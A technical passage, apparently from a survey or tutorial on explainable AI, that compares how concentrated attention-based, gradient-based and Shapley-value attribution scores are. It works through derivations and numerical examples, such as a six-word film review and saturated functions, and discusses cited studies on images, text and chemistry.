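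In a study of solubility, the attention-based scores were the sparse ones. Hödl, Kachman and colleagues (2024), in *What can attribution methods show us about chemical language models?*, fine-tuned MegaMolBART, a transformer pre-trained on about 1.45 billion SMILES strings, to predict how well substances dissolve in water. Their transformer-specific method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, averages over the eight heads, and accumulates the results through the six layers much as rollout does.

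Hödl and colleagues describe the method's scores as "relatively sparse" compared with SHAP's. The method picked out particular atoms, such as chlorine attached to an aromatic ring. SHAP gave positive scores to oxygen and nitrogen atoms and negative scores to the carbon skeleton, which makes up much of a typical organic molecule.

Part of this contrast arises because the attention-based method discards negative scores, while SHAP keeps them. As in the film review example, discarding them can make a list more concentrated even when the model is the same.

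Hödl and colleagues also applied the two methods to different versions of the model. The attention-based method needs a model that predicts from a special readout token, while they ran SHAP on a version that averages the vectors of all the tokens. Averaging may spread the credit more evenly. They also compared sparsity by eye, and their introduction calls both methods sparse. The study is therefore weak evidence that SHAP generally spreads scores more evenly than attention, but it shows that an attention-based method can concentrate its scores on a few tokens when it also uses gradients.

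### Images and spectra

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen explanation methods on eight image classifiers, using a sparseness score as one of their measures. They could compute attention rollout for only one of their seven vision transformers, ViT-B/16, because the others have no single table of attention from a classification token to every part of the image. They could therefore compare rollout with gradients and SHAP only on that model.

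Even on one model, a difference in resolution between the maps can distort a comparison of their sparseness. ViT-B/16 divides an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Attention rollout gives one weight to each patch, while a gradient map gives a score to each pixel. Suppose an image has two patches of four pixels each, and one pixel in each patch scores 1 and the rest score 0. The Gini index is 0.75 over the eight pixels but 0 over the two patches, because the patch totals are equal. A gradient map can therefore look much more concentrated than an attention map even if both spread their scores over the patches identically.

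The concentration of attention also varies a lot between heads in a single vision transformer. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the Gini index to separate heads with spiked attention from heads with diffuse attention, and gives the spiked heads more weight in the final explanation. The resulting explanation will tend to be more concentrated than a plain average over the same heads.

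Gradient methods don't always concentrate scores on a small part of an image. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) compares several of them on ViT-B/16, using pictures of objects such as a Siamese cat and an artichoke. Expected gradients, the calculation behind SHAP's GradientExplainer, spread scores into the background. So did SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The paper's own method, Reveal-IG, also builds on gradients but kept most of its scores inside the object's outline. The comparison is again visual, and the chosen examples favour the new method.

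Two methods can also give very different sparseness values for the same image. For the satellite picture labelled "forest", *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* reports a sparseness of 0.08 for occlusion and 0.47 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. Neither method uses attention weights, so a gap this large can occur even when attention isn't one of the methods compared.

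Even a single method can concentrate its scores on a few inputs or spread them over many, depending on its baseline. In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) explained why a classifier labeled a handwritten digit a 0 rather than a 6. With an all-zero baseline, the scores covered the whole digit. They then trained a generator to produce a realistic 6 that resembled the original 0. With that image as the baseline, the scores from integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and a version of SHAP focused on the few strokes that distinguish the two digits. The scores were less concentrated when the baseline was the nearest 6 from the training data, which differed from the 0 in many irrelevant ways.

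SHAP can also give high scores to many inputs when they are correlated. *SPEAR* (2026), which studies models that predict material properties from measurements such as diffraction patterns, reports that SHAP may assign high importance to several peaks that vary together even if only one is physically responsible. *SPEAR* also criticizes ordinary attention, but for shifting unpredictably between similar samples, which is a problem of stability rather than spread.

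### Method, task and input length

The labels "gradient", "SHAP" and "attention" are too broad to predict how concentrated the scores will be. Methods with the same label differ in their baselines, in whether they keep negative scores, and in how they combine heads and layers. The results above suggest these choices can matter as much as the label.

How concentrated the scores are can depend more on the task than on the attention function. In Meister and colleagues' softmax transformer, the normalised entropy of word influence on hidden states was 0.76 for IMDb and 0.48 for newsgroup posts, a gap of 0.28. Replacing softmax with sparsemax never changed this entropy by more than 0.10.

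The effect of input length is harder to isolate because datasets with longer texts also differ in other ways, but length can reverse a comparison. For the BiLSTM with softmax, normalised entropy was 0.93 on SST, which consists of single sentences, and 0.71 on IMDb, which consists of whole reviews. The scores are therefore more concentrated in the reviews relative to their length, but a reader would have more words to look at. A normalised entropy of 0.93 in a 20-token sentence corresponds to an effective number of 16 words, while 0.71 in a 200-token review corresponds to 43.

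## Why gradient scores can pile up on a few inputs

Gradient scores concentrated on a few inputs in some of these comparisons and spread across many in others. A model with a single attention step is simple enough to show exactly why they concentrate.

### The gradient of a one-layer attention model

Lopardo and colleagues derived the gradient for a classifier with one layer of attention heads and a linear readout. With one head, the output is

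$$f = \sum_j \alpha_j s_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight that the classification token gives to token $j$, and $s_j$ is that token's value score. If the model has no bias terms, the value score is a dot product $s_j = u \cdot x_j$, where $x_j$ is the token's embedding and the vector $u$ combines the value matrix with the readout. The attention logit, which is the number that goes into the softmax, is also a dot product, $z_j = c \cdot x_j$. The vector $c$ combines the key matrix with the classification token's query and includes the division by $\sqrt{d}$.

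A small change in the embedding $x_i$ affects the output by two routes. The first is through the token's own value score, $s_i$. The output changes by $\alpha_i$ for each unit of $s_i$, and the gradient of $s_i$ is $u$, so this route contributes $\alpha_i u$ to the gradient.

The second route runs through the attention weights. Raising the logit $z_i$ raises the token's own weight at the rate $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$ and lowers every other weight $\alpha_j$ at the rate $\alpha_i\alpha_j$. Multiplying these rates by the value scores and adding them up gives

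$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i} = \alpha_i s_i - \alpha_i\sum_j \alpha_j s_j = \alpha_i (s_i - f)$$

The gradient of $z_i$ is $c$, so the two routes together give

$$\nabla_{x_i} f = \alpha_i\, u + \alpha_i\,(s_i - f)\, c$$

The first term is the attention weight times a vector that is the same for every token. The second grows with the distance between the token's value score and $f$, which is the weighted average of all the value scores. With several heads, the gradient is the average of this expression over the heads. (The derivation holds the query fixed, so it doesn't cover the classification token's own embedding.)

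Both terms contain $\alpha_i$, so a token with no attention has no gradient. Lopardo and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why attention and gradient scores often correlate, though they warn that this may not hold in deeper models. The formula also shows how gradients can be more concentrated than attention, since if two tokens get equal attention, the one with the more unusual value score can have a much larger gradient.

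### Gradients for the six-word review

In the review "the film was long but superb", the attention weights are 0.20 for "film" and "superb" and 0.15 for the other words. Logits of 0.288 and 0 produce these weights, because $e^{0.288}$ is 4/3. To compute gradient norms we also need the lengths of $u$ and $c$ and the angle between them. Suppose both have length 1 and they are orthogonal. The gradient norm is then

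$$\|\nabla_{x_i} f\|_2 = \alpha_i\sqrt{1 + (s_i - f)^2}$$

For "superb", whose value score is 4 when the output is 0.75, this is $0.20 \times \sqrt{1 + 3.25^2} = 0.68$.

Since $u \cdot x_i = s_i$ and $c \cdot x_i = z_i$, gradient times input equals

$$\alpha_i s_i + \alpha_i (s_i - f)\, z_i$$

For "superb" this is $0.80 + 0.65 \times 0.288 = 0.99$.

| Token | Attention weight | Gradient norm | Gradient × input |
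|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0 |
| film | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| was | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0 |
| long | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| but | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0 |
| superb | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Top-1 share | 20% | 39% | 81% |
| Effective number | 5.9 | 5.2 | 1.9 |

The gradient norms are only a little more concentrated than attention. "The" contributes nothing to the output, but it has a norm of 0.19 because changing its embedding would change the output. Gradient times input gives "the" a score of 0 because its value score and its logit are both 0. So most of the added concentration in this example comes from multiplying the gradient by the word's embedding.

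These numbers depend on the assumptions. If $u$ and $c$ pointed in almost the same direction, the two terms for "superb" would add up instead of being perpendicular, and the effective number for the gradient norms would fall to about 2.9. Gradient times input doesn't depend on the angle, but does depend on the level of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit wouldn't change the attention weights or the output, but would raise the effective number for gradient times input from 1.9 to 3.7.

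A claim that "saliency" is concentrated means little unless the analyst names the score they computed. Even "gradient times input" can refer to different scores. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* multiplies each component of the gradient by the matching component of the embedding and then takes the L2 norm of the products, whereas the usual method adds them up. Positive and negative products can cancel in a sum but not in a norm, so words that would score near zero under the usual method can keep a sizeable score. This may be one reason why gradient times input scores weren't sharply concentrated in that study.

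### Closed gates and repeated multiplication

Many networks contain units that can switch off completely. A ReLU unit with a negative input has a derivative of zero, so no gradient passes through it. Take

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3 - 5)$$

At $(1, 1, 1)$ the first unit is on and the second is off, so the gradient is $(2, 0, 0)$ and the effective number of inputs is 1. At $(1, 3, 3)$ both units are on, so the gradient of the same function is $(2, 1, 1)$ and the effective number is 2.8.

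Max pooling, a common step in image classifiers, has a similar effect. It keeps only the largest value in each small patch, so only that value gets a nonzero derivative. In a large network, each input usually feeds many units, some of which are on, so exact zeros are less common than in this example.

Depth can also concentrate gradients. By the chain rule, the derivative along a path through the network is a product with one factor per layer. Suppose the factor for one input is 1.5 times the factor for another at every layer. After one layer, their shares are 60% and 40%. After six layers, the ratio is $1.5^6$, or about 11, and the shares are 92% and 8%. But this example assumes that the same input has the larger factor at every layer. A real gradient is a sum over a huge number of paths whose factors vary in size and sign, so it can just as easily be noisy.

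### Large inputs and the choice of zero

Gradient times input can concentrate on one input simply because its value is large. If $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and the inputs are 10, 1 and 1, the gradients are equal and their effective number is 3. Multiplying by the inputs gives the first one 83% of the total and lowers the effective number to 1.8.

The plain gradient isn't safer, because it depends on the units of each input. Suppose a credit score rises by one point for each thousand dollars of income and one point for each year of employment. If income is measured in thousands of dollars, the two gradients are equal. If it is measured in dollars, the gradient for income is 0.001, so the gradient for employment makes up 99.9% of their sum. Multiplying each gradient by its input cancels this effect, because switching to dollars makes the income figure a thousand times larger and its gradient a thousand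 times smaller.

Gradient times input still depends on where the input's scale puts zero. For example, a model could represent the same person by an age of 40 or a birth year of 1986. The gradient has the same size either way, but gradient times input is about 50 times larger for the birth year.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested how strongly this kind of dependence affects explanations of image classifiers. They used 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs and a translucent white watermark, and trained convolutional networks in three settings:

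- **confounded**, with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats;
- **balanced**, with the watermark on half of each;
- **no watermark** in any training image.

They then explained predictions for the same test images with and without the watermark, using integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, deconvolution (a modified gradient method) and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation. They measured the average absolute score of a pixel in the watermarked area, divided by the average over the whole image.

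This ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent, for all five methods and all three training settings. The watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12% of the image, so a ratio of 2 gives it about 24% of the total score. The score clearly shifts towards the watermark, but it is far from being concentrated on one or two inputs.

The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the model was confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. Yet the confounded models' AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the class, while the balanced models' AUROC stayed at about 0.89. An analyst would have found it very hard to tell from the scores which model relied on the watermark.

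Clark and colleagues then inverted the colour encoding, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures were the same, and the retrained models were about as accurate. But GradientSHAP and one of the relevance propagation variants now gave the watermarked area lower scores than before the watermark was added. Integrated gradients also gave it lower scores in the confounded and balanced settings, but showed no visible shift in the third setting. Deconvolution and the other relevance propagation variant still gave it higher scores.

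They conclude that the visual salience of image structures drives the scores far more than what the model has learned. The comparison of confounded and balanced models supports this well. The high scores from models trained without watermarks are weaker evidence, because the watermark lowered those models' AUROC from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on confounded ones. The reversal under inverted colours also has a fairly simple explanation for integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, which both multiply by the distance from an all-zero baseline. Inverting the encoding turns that baseline from a black image into a white one, so a pale watermark goes from being far from the baseline to being close to it.

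Clark and colleagues didn't test plain gradients, which have no such multiplication. Their results are therefore a reason for caution about scores that depend on a baseline or on the input's value, but they don't show whether gradient norms follow brightness in the same way.

### Training that makes gradients sparse

How a model was trained can matter as much as the attribution method. Adversarial training alters each example to increase the model's error as much as possible within a limit, then trains the model on the altered example. The limit is usually that no pixel or column may change by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$.

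Chalasani and colleagues showed in 2020 why this favours sparse explanations in a one-layer model. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the loss be $g(-y\, w \cdot x)$, where $g$ is an increasing function. The worst alteration moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, which turns the loss into

$$g\Big(\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| - y\, w \cdot x\Big)$$

Training now penalizes every non-zero weight. Chalasani and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, a training step on average shrinks the weights of a group of inputs if their association with the label is weaker than $\varepsilon$. Inputs with a stronger association can keep their weights. In a one-layer model, the gradient is proportional to the weights, so sparse weights produce a sparse gradient.

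L1 regularisation, an older technique, adds the sum $\sum_i |w_i|$ directly to the training objective. The table gives the average increase in the Gini index of integrated gradients relative to ordinary training.

| Data | Model | Adversarial training | L1 regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | convolutional network | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | convolutional network | 0.06 | 0.008 |
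| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | convolutional network | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Mushroom | logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spambase (emails) | logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The two techniques work about equally well for logistic regression, as the theory suggests. L1 regularisation does little for deep networks, which can have many zero weights and still connect every pixel to the output.

These figures are for integrated gradients, and Chalasani and colleagues found similar gains for DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) also measured the plain gradient. For each dataset, it used 1,000 test images that all of its models classified correctly.

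| Data | Plain gradient, ordinary → adversarial | Integrated gradients, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.71 |
| ImageNette (larger photos) | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.63 → 0.66 |

Adversarial training raised the Gini index of the plain gradient by about 0.2 on the first two datasets and hardly at all on ImageNette. The limit $\varepsilon$ was 0.1 for the first two and 1/255 for ImageNette, which may explain the difference. Integrated gradients were more concentrated than plain gradients in every case. This fits the six-word example, where most of the increase in concentration came from multiplying by the input, although integrated gradients also average over a path. On Fashion-MNIST, the black background pixels further raise the Gini index of integrated gradients.

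Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They studied a training objective closely related to adversarial training, in the limit where the amount of data and number of hidden units grow and $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero at a suitable rate. They proved that when many functions fit the data equally well in this limit, the trained networks approach one that minimises the average L1 norm of the input gradient plus a penalty for complexity.

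An L1 penalty favours gradients concentrated on a few inputs. The gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ have the same L2 length, but their L1 norms are 1 and 1.41. The penalty is on the L1 norm because training limits the change in each pixel. If training limited the total L2 length of the alterations instead, the penalty would be on the L2 norm, which is the same for both gradients. The theorem also concerns a limit and doesn't directly establish how sparse the gradients of a real deep network will be. The measurements are better evidence for that.

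A sharper gradient map from an adversarially trained model explains a different model from the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, Bhusal and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 80.5% of the test images correctly, against 90.9% for the ordinary network. Its sparse map doesn't show that the ordinary network also used only a few pixels.

### Noisy gradients and smoothing

Bhusal and colleagues describe the gradient maps of ordinarily trained networks as noisy and diffuse, and the maps' Gini values support this. If every pixel's score were drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, the Gini index of the absolute scores would be about 0.41. The maps from the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had a Gini index of 0.49, which isn't much more concentrated than noise.

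A little noise on each of many inputs can add up to more than a large gradient on one. Suppose one of 1,001 inputs has a gradient of 1 and the others have an average absolute gradient of 0.01. That one input still ranks first, with a gradient a hundred times the average of the others, but it has only 9% of the total absolute gradient.

Noise may also explain why gradient scores had higher entropy than attention in the machine translation study. The gradient maps were more spread out for mBART, which has 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers, than for Marian-MT, which has six of each. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* suggests that gradients lose sharpness as they pass back through more layers. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because mBART is also about eight times larger and covers many more languages. Comparing layers within each model is more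 convincing. Gradient times activation had lower entropy at the encoder's last layer than at its first, so the scores were sharper when the gradient crossed fewer layers.

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input, as SmoothGrad does, can concentrate the scores or spread them out. If the small gradients in the example above are independent between copies, averaging 100 copies shrinks them by a factor of about ten, and the first input's share rises from 9% to 50%. But averaging also mixes gradients from places where the model behaves differently, which can spread the scores. For example, the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has the gradient $(1, 0)$ at $(1.01, 1)$. If the added noise is much larger than the gap of 0.01, each input is the larger one in about half of the copies, so the average gradient is close to $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the effective number rises from 1 to about 2.

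Bhusal and colleagues instead put the smoothing inside the network, adding a block that blurs an early layer during adversarial training. The Gini index of the plain gradient fell only from 0.68 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10. They wanted this result because their aim was to make explanations more stable.

### Saturation

Gradient scores can also be concentrated on a few inputs because the important inputs have zero gradients. Consider $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(2, 2)$. The sum is 4, well above the cap of 1, so a small change in either input has no effect and both gradients are zero. Setting one input to zero leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough by itself, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. Each input's share of the total score is undefined here because the total is zero.

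Now add a third input with a small effect:

$$f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.1\,x_3$$

At $(2, 2, 1)$ the output is 1.1 and the gradient is $(0, 0, 0.1)$. The third input gets 100% of the total, and the effective number is 1, the minimum, even though that input supplies only 0.1 of the 1.1. Multiplying the gradient by the inputs doesn't help, because the first two scores stay at zero.

Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline give a flatter and more accurate list of scores in this case. On the way from $(0, 0, 0)$ to $(2, 2, 1)$, the sum of the first two inputs stays below the cap for the first quarter of the path, so their average gradient is 1/4. Each gets a score of 0.5, and the third input gets 0.1. The effective number is 2.5.

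### Probabilities and logits

A classifier's final step can saturate too. With two classes, the model usually computes the logit $f$ for the positive class and converts it into a probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-f})$. As $f$ grows, $p$ approaches 1 and its gradient shrinks towards zero. An analyst can explain either number. With plain gradients, the choice doesn't change which inputs stand out, because switching from $f$ to $p$ multiplies every input's gradient by the same factor, $p(1 - p)$.

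For gradients it makes no difference to the shares. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1 - p)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every input, so it shrinks all the gradient norms in the same proportion and leaves their shares unchanged. In the review, $f$ is 0.75 and $p$ is 0.68, so the factor is 0.22. The gradient norm for "superb" falls from 0.68 to 0.15, but "superb" still has 39% of the total. With a logit of 7.5, the factor would be about 0.0006 and the gradients would be tiny, but a heat map that divides every score by the largest one would look the same. The shares changed in the saturation example because the cap applied to only some of the inputs.

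This holds for any network with a single logit. With three or more classes, the probability of one class depends on every class's logit, and each logit has its own gradient. Explaining the probability combines these gradients, so the shares can change.

Chalasani and colleagues proved that in a one-layer model, each input's share of the integrated gradients total also doesn't depend on the function that turns the weighted sum into an output. In deeper models the shares can depend on it, because the factor $p(1-p)$ varies along the path from the baseline and gives more weight to the part where the probability is changing fastest. Shapley values also generally change when the analyst explains the probability instead of the logit, because they depend on differences between outputs that may be far apart.

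## When Shapley values concentrate and when they split credit

The Shapley formula follows from four requirements, or axioms. They apply to the function $v(S)$, which is the model's output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, state them in roughly this form:

- **Efficiency:** the scores sum to the output minus the baseline output.
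- **Symmetry:** two inputs get the same score if exchanging one for the other never changes $v$.
- **Dummy:** an input gets zero if adding it never changes $v$.
- **Additivity:** if $v$ is the sum of two functions, each input's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one scoring rule satisfies all four properties. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) points out that one model can still have many sets of Shapley values, because the scores depend on $v$, which an analyst can define in many ways. Some of these sets are much more concentrated than others.

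### How each axiom affects the spread

The dummy axiom favours short lists of credited inputs because it gives zero credit to any input the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to diabetes data with the lasso, a regression method whose L1 penalty sets weak coefficients to zero. Only three of the ten inputs had nonzero coefficients: 399 for body mass index, 291 for one of the blood measurements and 4.9 for blood pressure. If absent inputs take their values from a fixed baseline, the other seven inputs score exactly zero. For a patient whose three values are equally far from the baseline, the shares are 57%, 42% and 1%, and the effective number of inputs is about 2.

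Efficiency fixes only the sum of the signed scores, so it doesn't limit how concentrated they are. Two scores that sum to 2 could be 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 101 and −99. Efficiency does guarantee at least one non-zero score when the output differs from the baseline output, whereas gradients can all be zero when a function saturates. At $(2, 2, 1)$, the saturated function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.1\,x_3$ has a non-zero gradient only for its third input, but its Shapley values from an all-zero baseline are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1.

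When a model averages many parts that use different inputs, additivity spreads its Shapley values across those inputs. Suppose a forest averages two decision trees, one that uses only income and one that uses only age, and each tree's output is 1 above its baseline. Each tree's one input gets a score of 1, so income and age each get 0.5 in the forest.

The symmetry axiom forces inputs to share credit. For the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with all three inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, an analyst could always switch the inputs on in the order 1, 2, 3 and credit each with the change it causes. The output stays at 0 until the third input is switched on, so that input gets all the credit. This rule satisfies the other three axioms. The Shapley value instead averages over all six orders and gives each input 1/3, which raises the effective number from 1 to 3. Sundararajan and Najmi use nearly the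 same example to refute Lundberg and Lee's claim that their other conditions made symmetry redundant.

### Interactions

Any $v$ breaks down into the effects of single inputs and the effects of interactions, which appear only when every member of a group is present. Let $m(T)$ be what the group $T$ adds beyond the effects of all its smaller subgroups. The Shapley value is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

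An input's Shapley value is its full individual effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. Shapley values therefore concentrate when a few inputs have large individual effects, and spread when the output depends on large groups of inputs acting together.

Sundararajan and Najmi's example of $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ shows how Shapley values differ from integrated gradients. With an all-zero baseline and the input $(5, 1)$, the first input alone produces 125, the second alone produces 1, and both together produce 216. The remaining 90 comes from their interaction. Shapley values split it equally even though the first input is five times as large, giving 170 and 46, or 79% and 21% of the total. Integrated gradients give a less even split of 180 and 36, or 83% and 17%, because they divide the total in proportion to the inputs when the function depends only on their sum.

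A logical AND is a pure interaction. Its output is 1 if all $k$ inputs are on and 0 otherwise. If the baseline has every input off, the output changes only when the last input is turned on. Each input is last in the same number of orders, so each gets a Shapley value of $1/k$.

A logical OR gives the same scores as an AND, but for the opposite reason. Its output is 1 as soon as any input is on, so the first input to come on gets the credit, and each input is first equally often. If a review contains ten positive words and any one of them is enough for a positive prediction, each word gets 10%. Deleting one word would leave the prediction unchanged, whereas deleting one input from an AND would bring the output down to 0, so equal Shapley values don't show whether the output depends on all of the inputs or needs only one.

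Rules that combine "and" with "or" can give uneven scores. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor, or has both a high income and a long employment record. For an applicant with all three, the guarantor gets 2/3 of the credit and the other two inputs get 1/6 each. The guarantor is decisive unless both other inputs are added first, which happens in a third of the orders. The effective number of inputs is 2.4.

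DeepSHAP doesn't always preserve these results, because it passes credit back through the network one layer at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if a network computes $x_1 x_2$ first and then multiplies by $x_3$, this procedure gives the inputs 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the network starts with $x_2 x_3$ instead, $x_1$ gets the 1/2. The function is the same in both cases, and its actual Shapley values are 1/3 each.

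### Rare values in linear models

A linear model has no interactions, so its Shapley values depend only on the effect of each input. Let $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, and let absent inputs take values drawn from the dataset, in which input $j$ has the mean $\mu_j$. Then

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j \mu_j$$

Switching on input $i$ replaces $w_i \mu_i$ with $w_i x_i$, whichever inputs are already on. The change is the same in every order, which explains the linear-model formula given earlier:

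$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

An input therefore needs both a large coefficient and an unusual value to dominate. Suppose a model has ten inputs, and a change of one standard deviation moves the output by 3 points for the first input and by 1 point for each of the others. For a person who is one standard deviation above average on everything, the first input has 25% of the total and the effective number is 9.1. For a person who is five standard deviations above average on the first input and one on the rest, its share rises to 63% and the effective number falls to 4.4. The model's coefficients are the same for both people, so a concentrated list can reflect an unusual person rather than a model that relies on few inputs.

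The effect is clearest when each input has only two possible values. In another example from Sundararajan and Najmi, $f = x + y$ and each input is either 1 or 2. If the first input equals 2 with probability $p$, its mean is $1 + p$, so its score is $1 - p$ when it equals 2. Suppose the first input equals 2 in 1% of cases and the second in 50%. At $(2, 2)$ the scores are 0.99 and 0.50. At $(1, 2)$ they are −0.01 and 0.50, so the second input has 98% of the total absolute score.

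Sundararajan and Najmi call the unequal scores at $(2, 2)$ a failure of symmetry, since the model treats the two inputs identically and both have the same value. But the symmetry axiom still holds for $v$, because the two inputs have different distributions in the data and so aren't interchangeable in $v$. The scores correctly show which input moved this prediction further from the average, but they are misleading if read as showing which input the model is more sensitive to.

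A single baseline replaces $\mu_i$ with a chosen value, which can remove an input from the explanation by giving it a score of 0. Chen and colleagues describe two equivalent linear models that include a person's gender. The first codes men as 0 and the second codes them as 1. For the same man, an all-zero baseline gives gender a score of 0 in the first model and −10 in the second, because the baseline person is a man in the first and a woman in the second. A baseline of average values gives the same score under both codings.

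An analyst can also choose a baseline to shorten the list of inputs that get credit. For a rejected loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on anything they can't change, such as age. Those inputs then score zero, and all the credit goes to inputs the applicant could act on.

### Duplicate inputs

The choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values matters most when inputs carry the same information. Suppose two identical columns each have a mean of 0, and the model is $f = x_1$. In the case to be explained, both columns equal 1.

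In the marginal version, also called *interventional*, $x_1$ still comes from the whole dataset when only $x_2$ is present. The expected output stays at 0, so $x_2$ gets 0, $x_1$ gets 1, and the effective number is 1. In the conditional version, knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so either column alone raises the expected output to 1. The columns therefore act as an OR and get 1/2 each, which makes the effective number 2.

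Weaker correlations give intermediate results. If the two inputs follow a joint bell curve with equal spread and a correlation of 0.8, the conditional scores are 0.6 and 0.4. The marginal scores are still 1 and 0.

Now suppose another model uses $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$. It makes the same predictions as $f = x_1$ whenever the two columns match. The conditional version gives both models scores of 1/2 and 1/2. The marginal version also gives the new model 1/2 and 1/2, but it gives $f = x_1$ scores of 1 and 0. Concentration in marginal scores can therefore depend on how training divided the weight between two redundant columns. A lasso may keep only one of them, while ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, tends to use both.

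Chen and colleagues accept both marginal and conditional Shapley values, for different purposes. Marginal values show which inputs the model's formula uses, which helps with debugging. Conditional values can reveal that a model relies on a protected characteristic through correlated inputs, but they can also credit an input the model never receives. In their example, a mortality model didn't use body mass index, but conditional values still gave body mass index high importance because it correlates with inputs such as arm circumference.

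The conditional version can also flatten the scores when the analyst averages only over exact matches and every value of every input is unique. The first input to come on then narrows the dataset to the single case under explanation, so it gets all the credit. Each of the $n$ inputs comes first equally often, so each gets $1/n$ regardless of how the model uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would have this effect. The effective number would be 10, although the model uses only three inputs. Averaging over similar patients instead of identical ones avoids this, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the scores then changed with the definition of "similar".

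The software's name may not show which version it uses. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose method in the SHAP package, normally uses the marginal version. TreeSHAP, which handles decision trees and forests, has both a marginal variant and one that Chen and colleagues classify as a biased estimate of the conditional version.

### Removing words from an attention model

Computing Shapley values for a text model also requires a rule for removing tokens. Suppose two tokens each have an attention weight of 0.5 and their value scores are 0 and 4, so the output is 2. If the analyst keeps the attention weights fixed and replaces an absent token's value score with zero, each token adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, and their Shapley values are 0 and 2.

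If the analyst deletes absent tokens instead, the softmax renormalises and the remaining token gets all the attention. The second token alone gives an output of 4. Adding the first token lowers this to 2, because it takes half of the attention. Assuming that an empty text gives an output of 0, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(0 - 0) + (2 - 4)\big] = -1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(4 - 0) + (2 - 0)\big] = 3$$

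Both pairs sum to 2. But the first token now has 25% of the absolute total, and the effective number rises from 1 to 1.8.

The same thing happens in the review "the film was long but superb". The table compares the two removal rules, with an output of 0 for an empty review.

| Word | Fixed attention | Renormalised attention |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | −0.17 |
| film | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| was | 0 | −0.17 |
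| long | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| but | 0 | −0.17 |
| superb | 0.80 | 1.81 |
| Total (before rounding) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Top-1 share | 76% | 61% |
| Effective number | 2.0 | 3.2 |

With renormalised attention, "the", "was" and "but" get negative scores because they draw attention away from "superb". Their absolute scores are larger than that of "film", which has a positive value score. The dummy axiom doesn't apply to them, since adding a neutral word changes $v$.

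Both rules are valid. Fixed attention shows what each word contributes to the computation that took place, while renormalised attention shows how the output would change for shorter texts. A third option is to replace absent words with a mask token, which would give different scores again because the token takes some attention and has its own value score.

### Probabilities, logits and several classes

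Explaining the probability instead of the logit can change Shapley shares a lot, even in a model with one logit, where the shares of plain gradients stay the same. Suppose the baseline logit is −4, and two inputs raise it by 6 and 3. The inputs don't interact on the logit scale, so their Shapley shares are 67% and 33%.

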